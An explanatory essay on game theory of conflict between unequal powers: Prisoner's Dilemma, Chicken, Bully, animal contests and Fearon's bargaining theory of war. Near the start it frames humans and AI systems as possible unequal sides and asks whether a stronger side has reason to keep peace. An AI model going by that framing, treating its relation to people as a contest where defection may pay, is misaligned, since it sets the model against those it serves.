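# Conflict Between Unequal Powers: When the Stronger Side Gains by Defecting and When Cooperation Still Wins

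## Two-player games, equilibrium, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Political scientists and economists use it to analyse wars, arms races, price competition and bargaining. Its two best-known models of conflict, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, give both parties the same moves, the same potential gain from cheating, and the same loss if the other cheats.

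Real conflicts are often between unequal sides. One state has the larger army, or one company could outlast its rival in a price war, and both sides know which of them would probably win. The same may become true of humans and AI systems, where the gap in power could be large and could keep growing. This raises the question of what each side should expect, and especially whether the stronger side has any reason besides goodwill to keep the peace. Symmetric games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken can't answer that question, but they provide the vocabulary for discussing it, and most models of unequal conflict start from their payoffs and change some of them.

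### Payoff tables and equilibrium

A payoff table sets out what each player gets from every combination of moves. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, uses two firms that sell the same product and must each choose a high or a low price. Their profits in dollars are:

| | Firm 2: high | Firm 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: high** | 1000, 1000 | −200, 1200 |
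| **Firm 1: low** | 1200, −200 | 600, 600 |

Firm 1 picks the row, firm 2 picks the column, and the first number in each cell is firm 1's profit. Both firms choose once, at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice.

For many purposes only the ranking of the payoffs matters. Firm 1's four payoffs could be replaced with 3, 2, 1 and 0, which put the outcomes in the same order. The sizes of the payoffs matter when chance is involved. A coin toss between payoffs of 3 and 0 is worth 1.5 on average, which is worse than a certain 2. If the 3 were 100 instead, the toss would be worth 50 on average, although the ranking would be the same.

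Firm 1 earns more by pricing low whether firm 2 prices high (1200 rather than 1000) or low (600 rather than a loss of 200). Pricing low is its *dominant strategy*, a move that is best whatever the other player does.

Many games have no dominant strategy. When two drivers meet on an unmarked road, each wants to keep left if the other keeps left, and right if the other keeps right. Such games still have a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Here, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). A year later, in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he stated its main assumption, that each participant acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". You can find the equilibria of a small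 table by marking each player's best reply to each move of the other. Any cell with both players' marks is an equilibrium.

An outcome is *efficient* if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. If two people have ten dollars to share, a split of five and five is efficient, and so is a split of nine and one. A split of four and four is not, because two dollars go to waste. Efficiency is a weak standard because it rules out waste but not unfairness, and this matters a good deal when one side can dictate terms.

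The last basic term is the *discount factor*, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff received one period later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now, and a payoff of 10 every year forever, starting today, is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. With δ = 0.5, the same stream is worth only 20. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Nash noticed early on that discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game ends after each round. So δ = 0.9 also describes a perfectly patient player who believes each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last. The single-round games below do not involve δ, but any argument about future retaliation must account for it.

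### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two suspects sit in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year for a minor offence. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the silent suspect serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Silence counts as cooperation with the other suspect, and informing counts as defection.

Game theorists label one player's four payoffs T, the temptation to defect alone; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating while the other defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma is any game in which both players rank them T, R, P, S from best to worst. In Osborne's numbers:

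| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant for the row player, and also for the column player, who faces the same payoffs. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because in every other outcome a player who is cooperating would gain by switching to defection. It is also the only inefficient outcome of the four. Each player gets 1, but both would get 2 if they cooperated.

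The firms in the pricing example are playing the same game as the suspects, since their payoffs of 1200, 1000, 600 and −200 follow the same order. Neither the firms nor the suspects would be helped by a promise unless something outside the game enforced it, because each player gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player with a dominant strategy needs to know only its own payoffs.

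Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians were studying military strategy. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor, invented the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Luce and Raiffa.

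Arms races are the standard military application of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Osborne notes that the game fits if each country would like best to be the only one with the bomb, then for neither to have it, then for both to have it, and least of all for only the other to have it. Arming, which is defection in this game, gives a country an advantage over a disarmed rival (T is better than R) and protects it from an armed one (P is better than S). The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a lawless world in which everyone disarms except one holdout. The others end up worse off than if nobody had disarmed, because the holdout can now subjugate them. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the lone cooperator is likewise always worse off than if both players had defected.

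Osborne reviews experiments in which students played the game against changing opponents. In the studies with low payoffs, between 50 and 94 percent defected, depending on the design. In a later experiment, 78 percent defected over the last ten of twenty rounds. Fewer defected when they could talk face to face, between 29 and 70 percent. Osborne considers the evidence inconclusive because experimenters pay subjects in money but cannot be sure they care only about money. If the numbers in the table are dollars and each player values a dollar for the other at more than fifty cents, cooperation becomes dominant and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Misjudging the opponent is not enough to explain cooperation, because defection is the better reply to any opponent. A player who cares only about its own payoff and chooses well will defect even if its guess about the other is wrong.

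### Chicken

Two drivers race towards each other on a narrow road, and the one who swerves loses face. Swerving is cooperation and driving on is defection. The players' ranking is now T, R, S, P, so the last two places have changed hands and mutual defection, the crash, is the worst result for both. Biologists know the same structure as the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a piece of food. The website Egwald reproduces a version with numbers from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

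| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −2 | −5, −5 |

In Chicken, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect (a payoff of 2 rather than 1) and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate (−2 rather than −5), so neither move is dominant. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either driver would gain by driving on, and a crash is not one because either would have gained by swerving. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other gives way, since neither player can gain by changing alone. Both are efficient, but each player prefers the one in which the other gives way.

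In Chicken, a driver who is certain that the other will not swerve has to swerve. A player can therefore win by visibly making its own defection certain, for instance by locking the steering. Punishing a defector also hurts the punisher. Answering defection with defection lowers a player's payoff from −2 to −5, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it raises the payoff from 0 to 1. A threat to fight back is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the side that makes it.

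If these were the only equilibria, nobody would ever crash. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, raises this problem for a similar game of international crisis, in which one side always submits in equilibrium and war never happens. He solves it by letting each player randomise with a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each move. Chicken has one equilibrium in which both players use mixed strategies.

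Let q be the chance that the opponent defects. Then, on average,

- cooperating pays 1 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 1 − 3q,
- defecting pays 2 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 2 − 7q.

If either expected payoff were higher, the player would choose that move, so a player is willing to randomize only when the two are equal. Setting 1 − 3q = 2 − 7q gives q = 1/4. Each driver therefore defects a quarter of the time and expects a payoff of 1/4, well below the 1 that each would get if both always swerved. On average, out of 16 meetings, both drivers swerve in 9, exactly one swerves in 6, and they crash in 1.

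Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats individual randomising as equivalent to a population in which a fixed share of players always makes one move and the rest always make the other. A mixed strategy in Chicken therefore doesn't require each driver to choose at random. In a flock of birds, q could be the share that always fights.

In Chicken, the equilibrium depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their ranking. In the glossary entry *Game of Chicken*, each driver loses 100 in a crash, a lone swerver loses 1, the driver who stays on course gains 1, and two swervers get 0. The ranking is the same as Rapoport's, but q, the chance that a driver stays on course, is 1/100, so a crash happens once in ten thousand meetings on average. A bigger prize makes aggression more likely. In a hawk–dove game, the teaching note *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies* doubles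 the payoff of an aggressive bird that meets a passive one, from 2 to 4, and changes nothing else. By the same calculation, the chance of aggression rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

The value of q came from the payoffs of the player who faces the risk, since q is whatever value leaves that player indifferent. Each side's chance of defecting in the mixed equilibrium therefore depends on the other side's payoffs, though this makes no visible difference when the players are identical.

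### The assurance game

Osborne's arms race depends on each country wanting to be the only one with the bomb. If bombs cost enough, a country may prefer that neither side arms, and want its own only for protection. The ranking is then R, T, P, S, and the result is an assurance game, also called the Stag Hunt after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Osborne gives this version for two countries, where cooperating means refraining from arms:

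| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country does best by matching its rival's choice, since cooperating yields 3 rather than 2 if the rival cooperates, and defecting yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and although both countries prefer the first, they can get stuck in the second. A country that believes its rival will refrain from arming with probability c expects 3c from refraining and 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c from arming, so refraining is better only if c is above one half. (At exactly one half it is indifferent, and there is a mixed equilibrium in which each country refrains half the time.) The threshold can be considerably higher with other payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's hunting version, a share of the stag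 is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing. Each hunter must then be more than 75 percent sure that the other will hunt the stag for it to be the better choice.

### What the symmetry hides

| Game | Ranking | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T, R, P, S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
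| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Defect | Cooperate | One defects, the other yields |
| Assurance game | R, T, P, S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |

In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a player can gain by defecting against a cooperator, which is not true in the assurance game. Both players also do worse under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. The two games differ in the best response to an opponent who is sure to defect, which is to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to cooperate in Chicken.

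All of this assumes that the two players are interchangeable. The rankings compare each player's payoffs only with one another, not with the opponent's. Multiplying one suspect's payoffs by a thousand leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same single equilibrium, even though that suspect now has far more to gain from defecting than the other. When the table is also symmetric, the mutual-defection payoff P is the same for both players, so the table cannot represent a war in which one side loses a few ships and the other loses its capital, or a war that the stronger side would prefer to peace. Because both players can always defect, the games also leave out an attack that destroys the victim's ability to retaliate.

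## Games in which the stronger side gains most by defecting

A modest advantage in strength is enough to change these games. The following example shows how, using illustrative numbers that do not come from a published model.

Two sides each hold 50 units of something both value, such as land. Each can keep the peace or attack, and they choose at the same time. In an open fight, the stronger side wins with probability p.

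- If neither side attacks, each keeps its 50 units.
- If both attack, the war destroys 20 of the 100 units and the winner takes the other 80.
- If only one side attacks, the war destroys 10 units and the winner takes 90. The attacker also has a first-strike advantage, which raises its chance of winning by 0.2 (or to certainty, if it was already above 0.8).

Each payoff is a side's chance of winning multiplied by what the winner takes. The stronger side expects 80p if both attack, 90(p + 0.2) if it attacks alone, and 90(p − 0.2) if the weaker side attacks alone. The weaker side expects the rest of the 80 or 90.

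When the sides are equal, p is 0.5. Attacking alone then yields T = 90 × 0.7 = 63, peace yields R = 50, open war yields P = 80 × 0.5 = 40, and keeping the peace while the other side attacks yields S = 90 × 0.3 = 27. Since T > R > P > S, equal sides face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

### From Prisoner's Dilemma to Deadlock

At p = 0.6 the payoffs are as follows, with the stronger side's first in each cell:

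| p = 0.6 | Weaker: peace | Weaker: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger: peace** | 50, 50 | 36, 54 |
| **Stronger: attack** | 72, 18 | 48, 32 |

Both sides still rank their own payoffs T > R > P > S, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking is the dominant strategy for each side, so they end up in a war that leaves both worse off than peace would.

The two sides have very different amounts at stake, though. The stronger side gains 22 units by attacking a peaceful opponent, while the weaker side gains only 4. War leaves the stronger side 2 units worse off than peace and the weaker side 18 units worse off, so the stronger side has only a slight incentive to escape the dilemma.

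At p = 0.7 it no longer wants to escape:

| p = 0.7 | Weaker: peace | Weaker: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger: peace** | 50, 50 | 45, 45 |
| **Stronger: attack** | 81, 9 | 56, 24 |

The stronger side now has *Deadlock preferences*, the ranking T, P, R, S, because it expects 56 units from open war and only 50 from peace. The weaker side has assurance preferences. It would keep the peace if it expected the stronger side to do so, because even a surprise attack would give it only an even chance at 90 units, which is worth less than the 50 it already holds. But attacking is the stronger side's dominant strategy, and against an attacker the weaker side gets 24 units by fighting and 9 by keeping the peace, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium.

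The weaker side does better by attacking once it puts the chance of being attacked above one quarter. If that chance is a, its expected payoff is 45 − 21a from attacking and 50 − 41a from keeping the peace. In an assurance game between equals, a credible reassurance can lower a and preserve the peace. Here the stronger side cannot honestly reassure the weaker side, because the weaker side is right to fear an attack.

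The war is not wasteful in this table either, because none of the other three cells is better for both sides. A peaceful split of 65 to 35 would be better for both, but the only peaceful split in the table is 50 to 50, and the two sides would have to bargain to change it.

Attack is the dominant strategy for the stronger side at every p from 0.5 upwards, but that side prefers war to peace only when 80p is greater than 50. This happens when p is above 0.625, or odds of five to three. The weaker side stops gaining from attacking a peaceful opponent at almost the same point, when p passes about 0.644.

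The threshold for the stronger side depends heavily on how destructive war is. If open war destroyed 30 units instead of 20, the stronger side would prefer it to peace only when p was above 0.714. If it destroyed 50, a side certain to win would only break even. The example shows that a side can come to prefer war because its chances have improved, with no change in its character or aims. It does not show that odds of five to three generally lead to war.

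### The option to yield

So far the victim of an attack has always fought. Suppose the weaker side can also give way. If it does, the stronger side takes 35 of the weaker side's 50 units and leaves it 15, and nothing is destroyed.

At p = 0.7 the weaker side would refuse these terms, since it expects 24 units from fighting. At p = 0.9 it expects only 8:

| p = 0.9 | Weaker: peace, yields if attacked | Weaker: attack |
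|---|---|---|
| **Stronger: peace** | 50, 50 | 63, 27 |
| **Stronger: attack** | 85, 15 | 72, 8 |

Attack is still dominant for the stronger side, which gets 85 rather than 50 if the weaker side does not attack and 72 rather than 63 if it does. At these odds the stronger side would even prefer a surprise attack by the weaker side, which leaves the stronger side with 63 on average, to the equal division. The weaker side's best reply to an attack is to yield, so in the only equilibrium the stronger side takes 85 units and the weaker side keeps 15.

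This outcome is efficient because all 100 units survive. It is also a disaster for the weaker side, which has lost 70 percent of what it had even though there was no fighting.

Submission saves 20 units compared with open war, with 13 going to the stronger side and 7 to the weaker. If the terms stay at 15 units whatever the odds, the weaker side fights as long as 80(1 − p) is greater than 15, or until p reaches about 0.81. Equal and moderately unequal sides therefore go to war, and the weaker side submits only when it faces much worse odds. The terms could also vary with the odds. At p = 0.9, the weaker side would accept anything above 8 units.

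### When the weaker side fights and when it submits

The tables follow a general rule. If attacking is the dominant strategy for the stronger side, the weaker side can expect an attack and only has to compare S, its payoff from not fighting back, with P, its payoff from war. It fights if P is higher and submits if S is higher. Its other two payoffs, T and R, do not affect the result because it receives them only if the stronger side does not attack.

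The rule requires more knowledge than the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player needs to know only its own payoffs. A weaker side without a dominant strategy has to know how the stronger side ranks the outcomes and that it will act on that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant, called a common knowledge Prisoner's Dilemma, in which only one player has a dominant reason to defect. The other player defects because it predicts that its opponent will, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

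Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer used the same reasoning in their 1966 catalogue, the standard one for two-player games with two moves each. It covers the 78 distinct games in which neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), which extends the catalogue to games with ties, describes how Rapoport and Guyer found the "natural outcome" of each game. If both players have a dominant move, both play it. If only one player has a dominant move, that player plays it and the other plays the best reply.

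Scholars of international crises call two of the resulting combinations Called Bluff and Bully. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing used both terms in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), which, according to *The Deterrence Project*, tested theories and models of crisis against sixteen cases. In both games, as usually defined, the weaker side has Chicken preferences (T, R, S, P). The stronger side usually has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences in Called Bluff and Deadlock preferences in Bully.

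| Stronger side's ranking | Weaker side prefers war to yielding (P above S) | Weaker side prefers yielding to war (S above P) |
|---|---|---|
| **T, R, P, S** | War that both sides like less than peace | Submission (Called Bluff) |
| **T, P, R, S** | War that the stronger side likes better than peace | Submission (Bully) |

Called Bluff and Bully have the same equilibrium, but they leave the weaker side in different positions. In the earlier example of 100 units at p = 0.6, if the stronger side demands only 15 units, the weaker side keeps 35 by yielding. Fighting would give it 32, so it yields, and the stronger side ends up with 65. (If the demand were 35 units, the weaker side would fight.) This game is Called Bluff, with payoffs for T, R, P and S of 65, 50, 48 and 36 for the stronger side and 54, 50, 32 and 35 for the weaker side.

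Suppose the weaker side threatens to fight rather than hand over the 15 units. If the stronger side believes the threat, it expects 48 from attacking and 50 from leaving things as they are, so it does better to drop the demand. But carrying out the threat would leave the weaker side 3 units worse off, which gives the stronger side reason to doubt it. Rapoport and Guyer call a game like this "threat vulnerable", meaning that the dissatisfied player could get the satisfied one to change its move by threatening to change its own. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* points out that such pressure cannot work in a game played only once, and Rapoport and Guyer later applied the idea to repeated games.

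In Bully, the threat is useless even if the stronger side believes it, because that side prefers war to peace. The game at p = 0.9 is similar but even more one-sided. If the weaker side fought to the end, it would reduce the stronger side's payoff from 85 to 72, which is still far above 50. In Rapoport and Guyer's terms, the outcome is "stable" because the dissatisfied player can do nothing about it.

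### Animal contests that strength settles

Biologists reached similar conclusions about animals, which fight much less than their weapons and the value of food, mates and territory would suggest. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed a hawk–dove game in which one animal is larger than the other. Each animal either escalates or displays, and a displaying animal retreats if its opponent escalates. Winning the prize adds V to an animal's payoff, and an injury subtracts D.

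The solution concept is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which no rare alternative can outperform once the whole population has adopted it. Natural selection produces the strategy, so the animals do not have to reason about each other. The strategy can depend on the animal's position, as in "escalate if larger, retreat if smaller".

If the animals are equal and the harm from an injury (D) exceeds the value of the prize (V), the stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/D. When D is twice V, each animal escalates half the time, a quarter of all meetings end in a fight, and the average payoff is V/4. If one animal is visibly larger and both act on the difference, the larger takes the prize, the smaller retreats, neither is injured, and the average of their payoffs rises to V/2.

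Whether this rule is stable depends on how likely the larger animal is to win and how bad an injury would be. With p as the larger animal's chance of winning, a smaller animal that fights back expects V(1 − p) − Dp, and one that retreats gets nothing. It therefore fights only if D/V is less than (1 − p)/p. This is the comparison of P with S again. The larger animal, facing an opponent that is certain to fight, expects Vp − D(1 − p), so it would rather retreat if D/V is greater than p/(1 − p). For p = 0.7 these conditions give three ranges:

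| Cost of injury relative to the prize, p = 0.7 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | Both animals escalate |
| Between 0.43 and 2.33 | The larger escalates and the smaller retreats |
| Above 2.33 | One escalates and the other retreats, but it could be either |

In the middle range of injury severity, escalating is the larger animal's dominant strategy, and the only stable result is that the smaller one submits. When injuries are worse than that, neither animal wants to fight an opponent that will not back down, so the contest is a game of Chicken. It then has a second solution, which Maynard Smith and Parker call paradoxical, in which the smaller animal escalates and the larger retreats. If every other small animal fights and every other large one retreats, a large animal that fights takes a 30 percent risk of a ruinous injury, which outweighs its better chance of winning.

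Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that the paradoxical solution is common in nature. It requires that the animals know for certain which of them is larger, and that size be an unreliable guide to who would win. They also studied contests in which one animal has more to gain. The owner of a territory, for example, may have built a nest there and would lose more by leaving than an intruder would. Both the sensible rule (the animal with more to gain persists) and its opposite are stable once established, but a population that starts by ignoring the difference evolves only towards the sensible rule.

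This argument about starting points matters because stability alone often doesn't determine which side wins. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a continuum of unequal equilibria in contests that end when one side gives up, a result they contrasted sharply with Maynard Smith and Parker's.

A difference in strength can settle a contest peacefully only if both animals can see it. Maynard Smith and Parker illustrate what happens when they can't, using two rams that butt heads in rounds. Winning the contest is worth 10 points, and losing successive rounds subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The rams know how unequal they are, but learn which of them is stronger only from the results. The smaller the difference, the more fighting this takes. If the stronger ram always wins, the loser of the first round leaves at once. If it wins 70 to 80 percent of rounds, a ram leaves after losing the third. Between equals,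 28 percent leave after losing the first round, and the other 72 percent stay until they lose the fourth.

If apparent size decides who gets the prize, an animal also gains by looking larger than it is. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, a rare animal that looks one size larger but behaves according to its true size always does better than its honest neighbours, provided that the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize. It never has to fight, because it escalates only against animals that retreat from it. Animals that can detect the bluff may then spread, but challenging a bluffer risks a fight, so bluffing is more likely to persist in species whose fights cause serious injury.

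The comparison with states or other lasting opponents fails in one respect, because Maynard Smith and Parker assume that the same kind of animal is sometimes the larger and sometimes the smaller. A rule that sacrifices the smaller animal can therefore still benefit, on average, the animals that follow it. A side that is always weaker gets only the smaller animal's share.

### When the stronger side moves first or binds itself

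In all these games, both sides choose at once. The order of moves matters most in Chicken-like contests, where a first move that is hard to undo leaves the other side to concede or fight. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a "strategic move", and Baliga and Sjostrom cite Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea as recent examples. A stronger side that moves first can rule out the paradoxical solution, but a weaker side that moves first can impose it, so moving first may matter more than being stronger. Moving first has no benefit when attack is already dominant for the stronger side and the weaker side would yield anyway.

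At p = 0.6, the stronger side cannot secure peace by moving first and simply pledging it. The weaker side would respond with a surprise attack, which would give it 54 instead of the 50 it gets from peace and leave the stronger side with 36. The stronger side needs to make a binding promise to keep the peace if the weaker side does and to fight otherwise. The weaker side then keeps the peace, because it would get only 32 by attacking.

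A binding promise to keep the equal division is worth 50 − 80p to the stronger side, where p is its chance of winning a war. This is the difference between its payoffs from peace and war. It is 10 units at p = 0.5, 2 units at p = 0.6, and zero at p = 0.625. Above that, the stronger side would refuse to bind itself to the equal division even if enforcement were free and perfect. Treaties and courts can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players want a solution, but here the stronger side expects to gain more from war.

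An unconditional pledge can work if war is somewhat more destructive. Suppose open war destroys 30 units, with p = 0.7 and everything else unchanged. The stronger side then expects 49 from war and the weaker side 21. Attack is still dominant for the stronger side, and when both sides choose at once the result is still war, though both would now do better under peace. But the weaker side would not gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, since that would bring it only 45. If the stronger side can visibly give up its ability to attack, the weaker side will keep the peace, and the stronger side will end up one unit better off than in war. If the weaker side gave up its ability to attack instead, the stronger side would attack and get 81. The stronger side's pledge must also be irreversible, because once the weaker side has stood down, the stronger side would gain 31 units by breaking it.

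Being able to make binding promises can also help a side that doesn't want an equal peace. At p = 0.9 the weaker side surrenders 35 units because it expects to keep the other 15. If it expects the stronger side to take more later and leave it with fewer than 8, it will fight. The stronger side would then get 72 units instead of 85, so it would give up as many as 13 to be able to guarantee that it will take no more.

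## Fighting and bargaining when one side is stronger

At p = 0.7 the stronger side prefers war to keeping half of the 100 units, but it would prefer 65 units without a war to both. If it can demand a larger share, it isn't obvious why it would ever fight. War destroys some of what the two sides could have divided, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division war would bring and sharing what they save. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any explanation of war between rational states must show what stops them from reaching such a deal.

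### The bargaining range

Take the same 100 units, with war destroying 20 of them, and leave out the first-strike advantage for now. The stronger side expects 80p from war and the weaker side 80(1 − p). If a peaceful division gives the stronger side x units, both sides prefer it to war when

- x is more than 80p, and
- 100 − x is more than 80(1 − p), which means that x is less than 80p + 20.

The divisions between these two limits make up the *bargaining range*.

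| p | Stronger side expects from war | Weaker side expects from war | Stronger side's share in the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.7 | 56 | 24 | 56 to 76 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |

The range is always 20 units wide, the amount that war destroys. Extra power moves the range in the stronger side's favour without closing it. An equal division falls inside the range at p = 0.5 but outside it at p = 0.7.

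Fearon concludes that rational states cannot be in Deadlock, where no agreement is better for both than war. He cites Snyder and Diesing's *Conflict Among Nations*, one of the sources of the game of Bully, as an influential work that makes this mistake. In his example, two players divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. The 100-unit example is closer to Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where war destroys a fixed fraction of what the sides are contesting.

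Where in the range the two sides settle depends on who can make a final offer. At p = 0.7, a stronger side that can say "take it or fight" will demand 76 and leave the weaker side 24, which is what the weaker side would expect from war. If the weaker side can make the final offer, it will offer 56 and keep 44. Making the final offer is therefore worth 20 units to either side. The weaker side's only leverage is that fighting it destroys some of what the two sides are dividing. Even a side that is certain to lose can hope for up to 20 units here, because defeating it would destroy that much. If defeating it would destroy only one unit, it could hope for at most one.

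The result rests on three assumptions: there is a true chance of winning that both sides could in principle know, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided. Risk aversion widens the range, because a risk-averse side values a guaranteed share more than a gamble with the same average payoff.

Divisibility looks like the weakest of the three, since two princes can't both have the same throne. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts they might have fought over. Powell takes the lottery idea further. If a prize worth 100 units cannot be split, the two sides could hold a draw that gives the stronger side a 70 percent chance of winning it. The draw is worth 70 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker, while war is worth 56 and 24. But if the stronger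 side loses the draw, it has nothing and can still start a war worth 56 to it. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as a kind of *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have the reason and power to break it.

### The first-strike condition

With the first-strike advantage back in the example, peace must be better for each side than a surprise attack, not just better than open war. At p = 0.7, the stronger side expects 81 units from a surprise attack and the weaker side expects 45. These add up to 126, but there are only 100 units to divide, so any division leaves at least one side better off attacking. If the stronger side gets 81, for example, the weaker side gets only 19 and would attack.

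Many divisions are still better for both sides than open war, but none is stable, because at least one side could do better by striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

A lone attack leaves 90 units, so if striking first adds f to either side's chance of winning, the two payoffs from attacking alone sum to 90 + 180f. Once f is above about 0.056, this sum exceeds the 100 units available to divide, and no division is safe. This threshold doesn't depend on p, as long as the bonus doesn't make either side certain to win, so a very unequal pair is no safer than an equal one. At f = 0.05 and p = 0.7, a safe division still exists, but the stronger side's share must lie between 67.5 and 68.5, a range of one unit instead of 20.

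Some kinds of offensive advantage don't have this effect. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the safe range narrows, but Fearon finds no commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care mainly about survival may become more cautious. Fearon also doubts that the extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 held strong views about the value of striking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range and so leave less room for other mistakes.

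### Hidden strength

So far both sides have known p. Suppose instead that p is 0.9 if the weaker side is fragile and 0.7 if it is resilient, and that only the weaker side knows which it is. The stronger side makes one final demand.

If the stronger side demands 76 units, the weaker side accepts whether it is fragile or resilient. If the stronger side demands 92, a fragile opponent accepts, since it would get only 8 from war, but a resilient one fights, and the stronger side gets 56 on average. The larger demand gains 16 units when it works and loses 20 when it fails, so it is the better choice if the chance that the opponent is resilient is below 16/36, or about 44 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, the stronger side expects 81.2 units from the larger demand and accepts a 30 percent risk of a war that neither side wanted. In Fearon's general version, the stronger side's best demand always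 carries some risk of war if its own costs of fighting are low enough.

If the weaker side says it is resilient, the stronger side has no reason to believe it, because a fragile side would gain 16 units by being believed and so would say the same. The weaker side must instead do something that a fragile side would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Such actions can themselves cause the war. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have sometimes fought wars they expected to lose in order to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

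He finds the same difficulty in the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia did about the untested Japanese army, and had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Russia refused Japan's repeated offers of a compromise because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing the plans its chances depended on.

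Disagreement about the odds has to be fairly large to rule out a deal. If each side uses its own estimate of its chance of winning, they together expect more than 100 units from war only when the estimates add up to more than 125 percent. A stronger side that puts its chance at 90 percent can still make a deal with a weaker side that puts its own at 30 percent, but not with one that puts its own at 40 percent.

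Doubt about strength is most dangerous between near-equals. Suppose a side's chance of winning is its share of the combined forces, and the weaker side's forces are either 20 percent above or 20 percent below the usual estimate of 100. An opponent with forces of 100 then has a chance of winning of either 0.45 or 0.56, while one with 900 has a chance of either 0.88 or 0.92. If the opponent makes the demand, it can gain about 8 units by guessing right in the first case and about 3 in the second, but it loses 20 by guessing wrong in either. It will therefore accept a risk of war of up to 29 percent against an equal, but only up to 13 percent against the much weaker side. Similarly, the rams that Maynard Smith and Parker discuss butted heads for longest when they were evenly matched.

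Scholars disagree about how many real wars hidden strength explains. If leaders learned about each other from bargaining, an opponent's refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in diplomatic records, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. Powell points to long civil wars. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength well. He also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims and concluding that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objected that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Hidden strength makes war possible, but whether a particular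 crisis leads to war is then partly a matter of chance.

### Shifting power and preventive war

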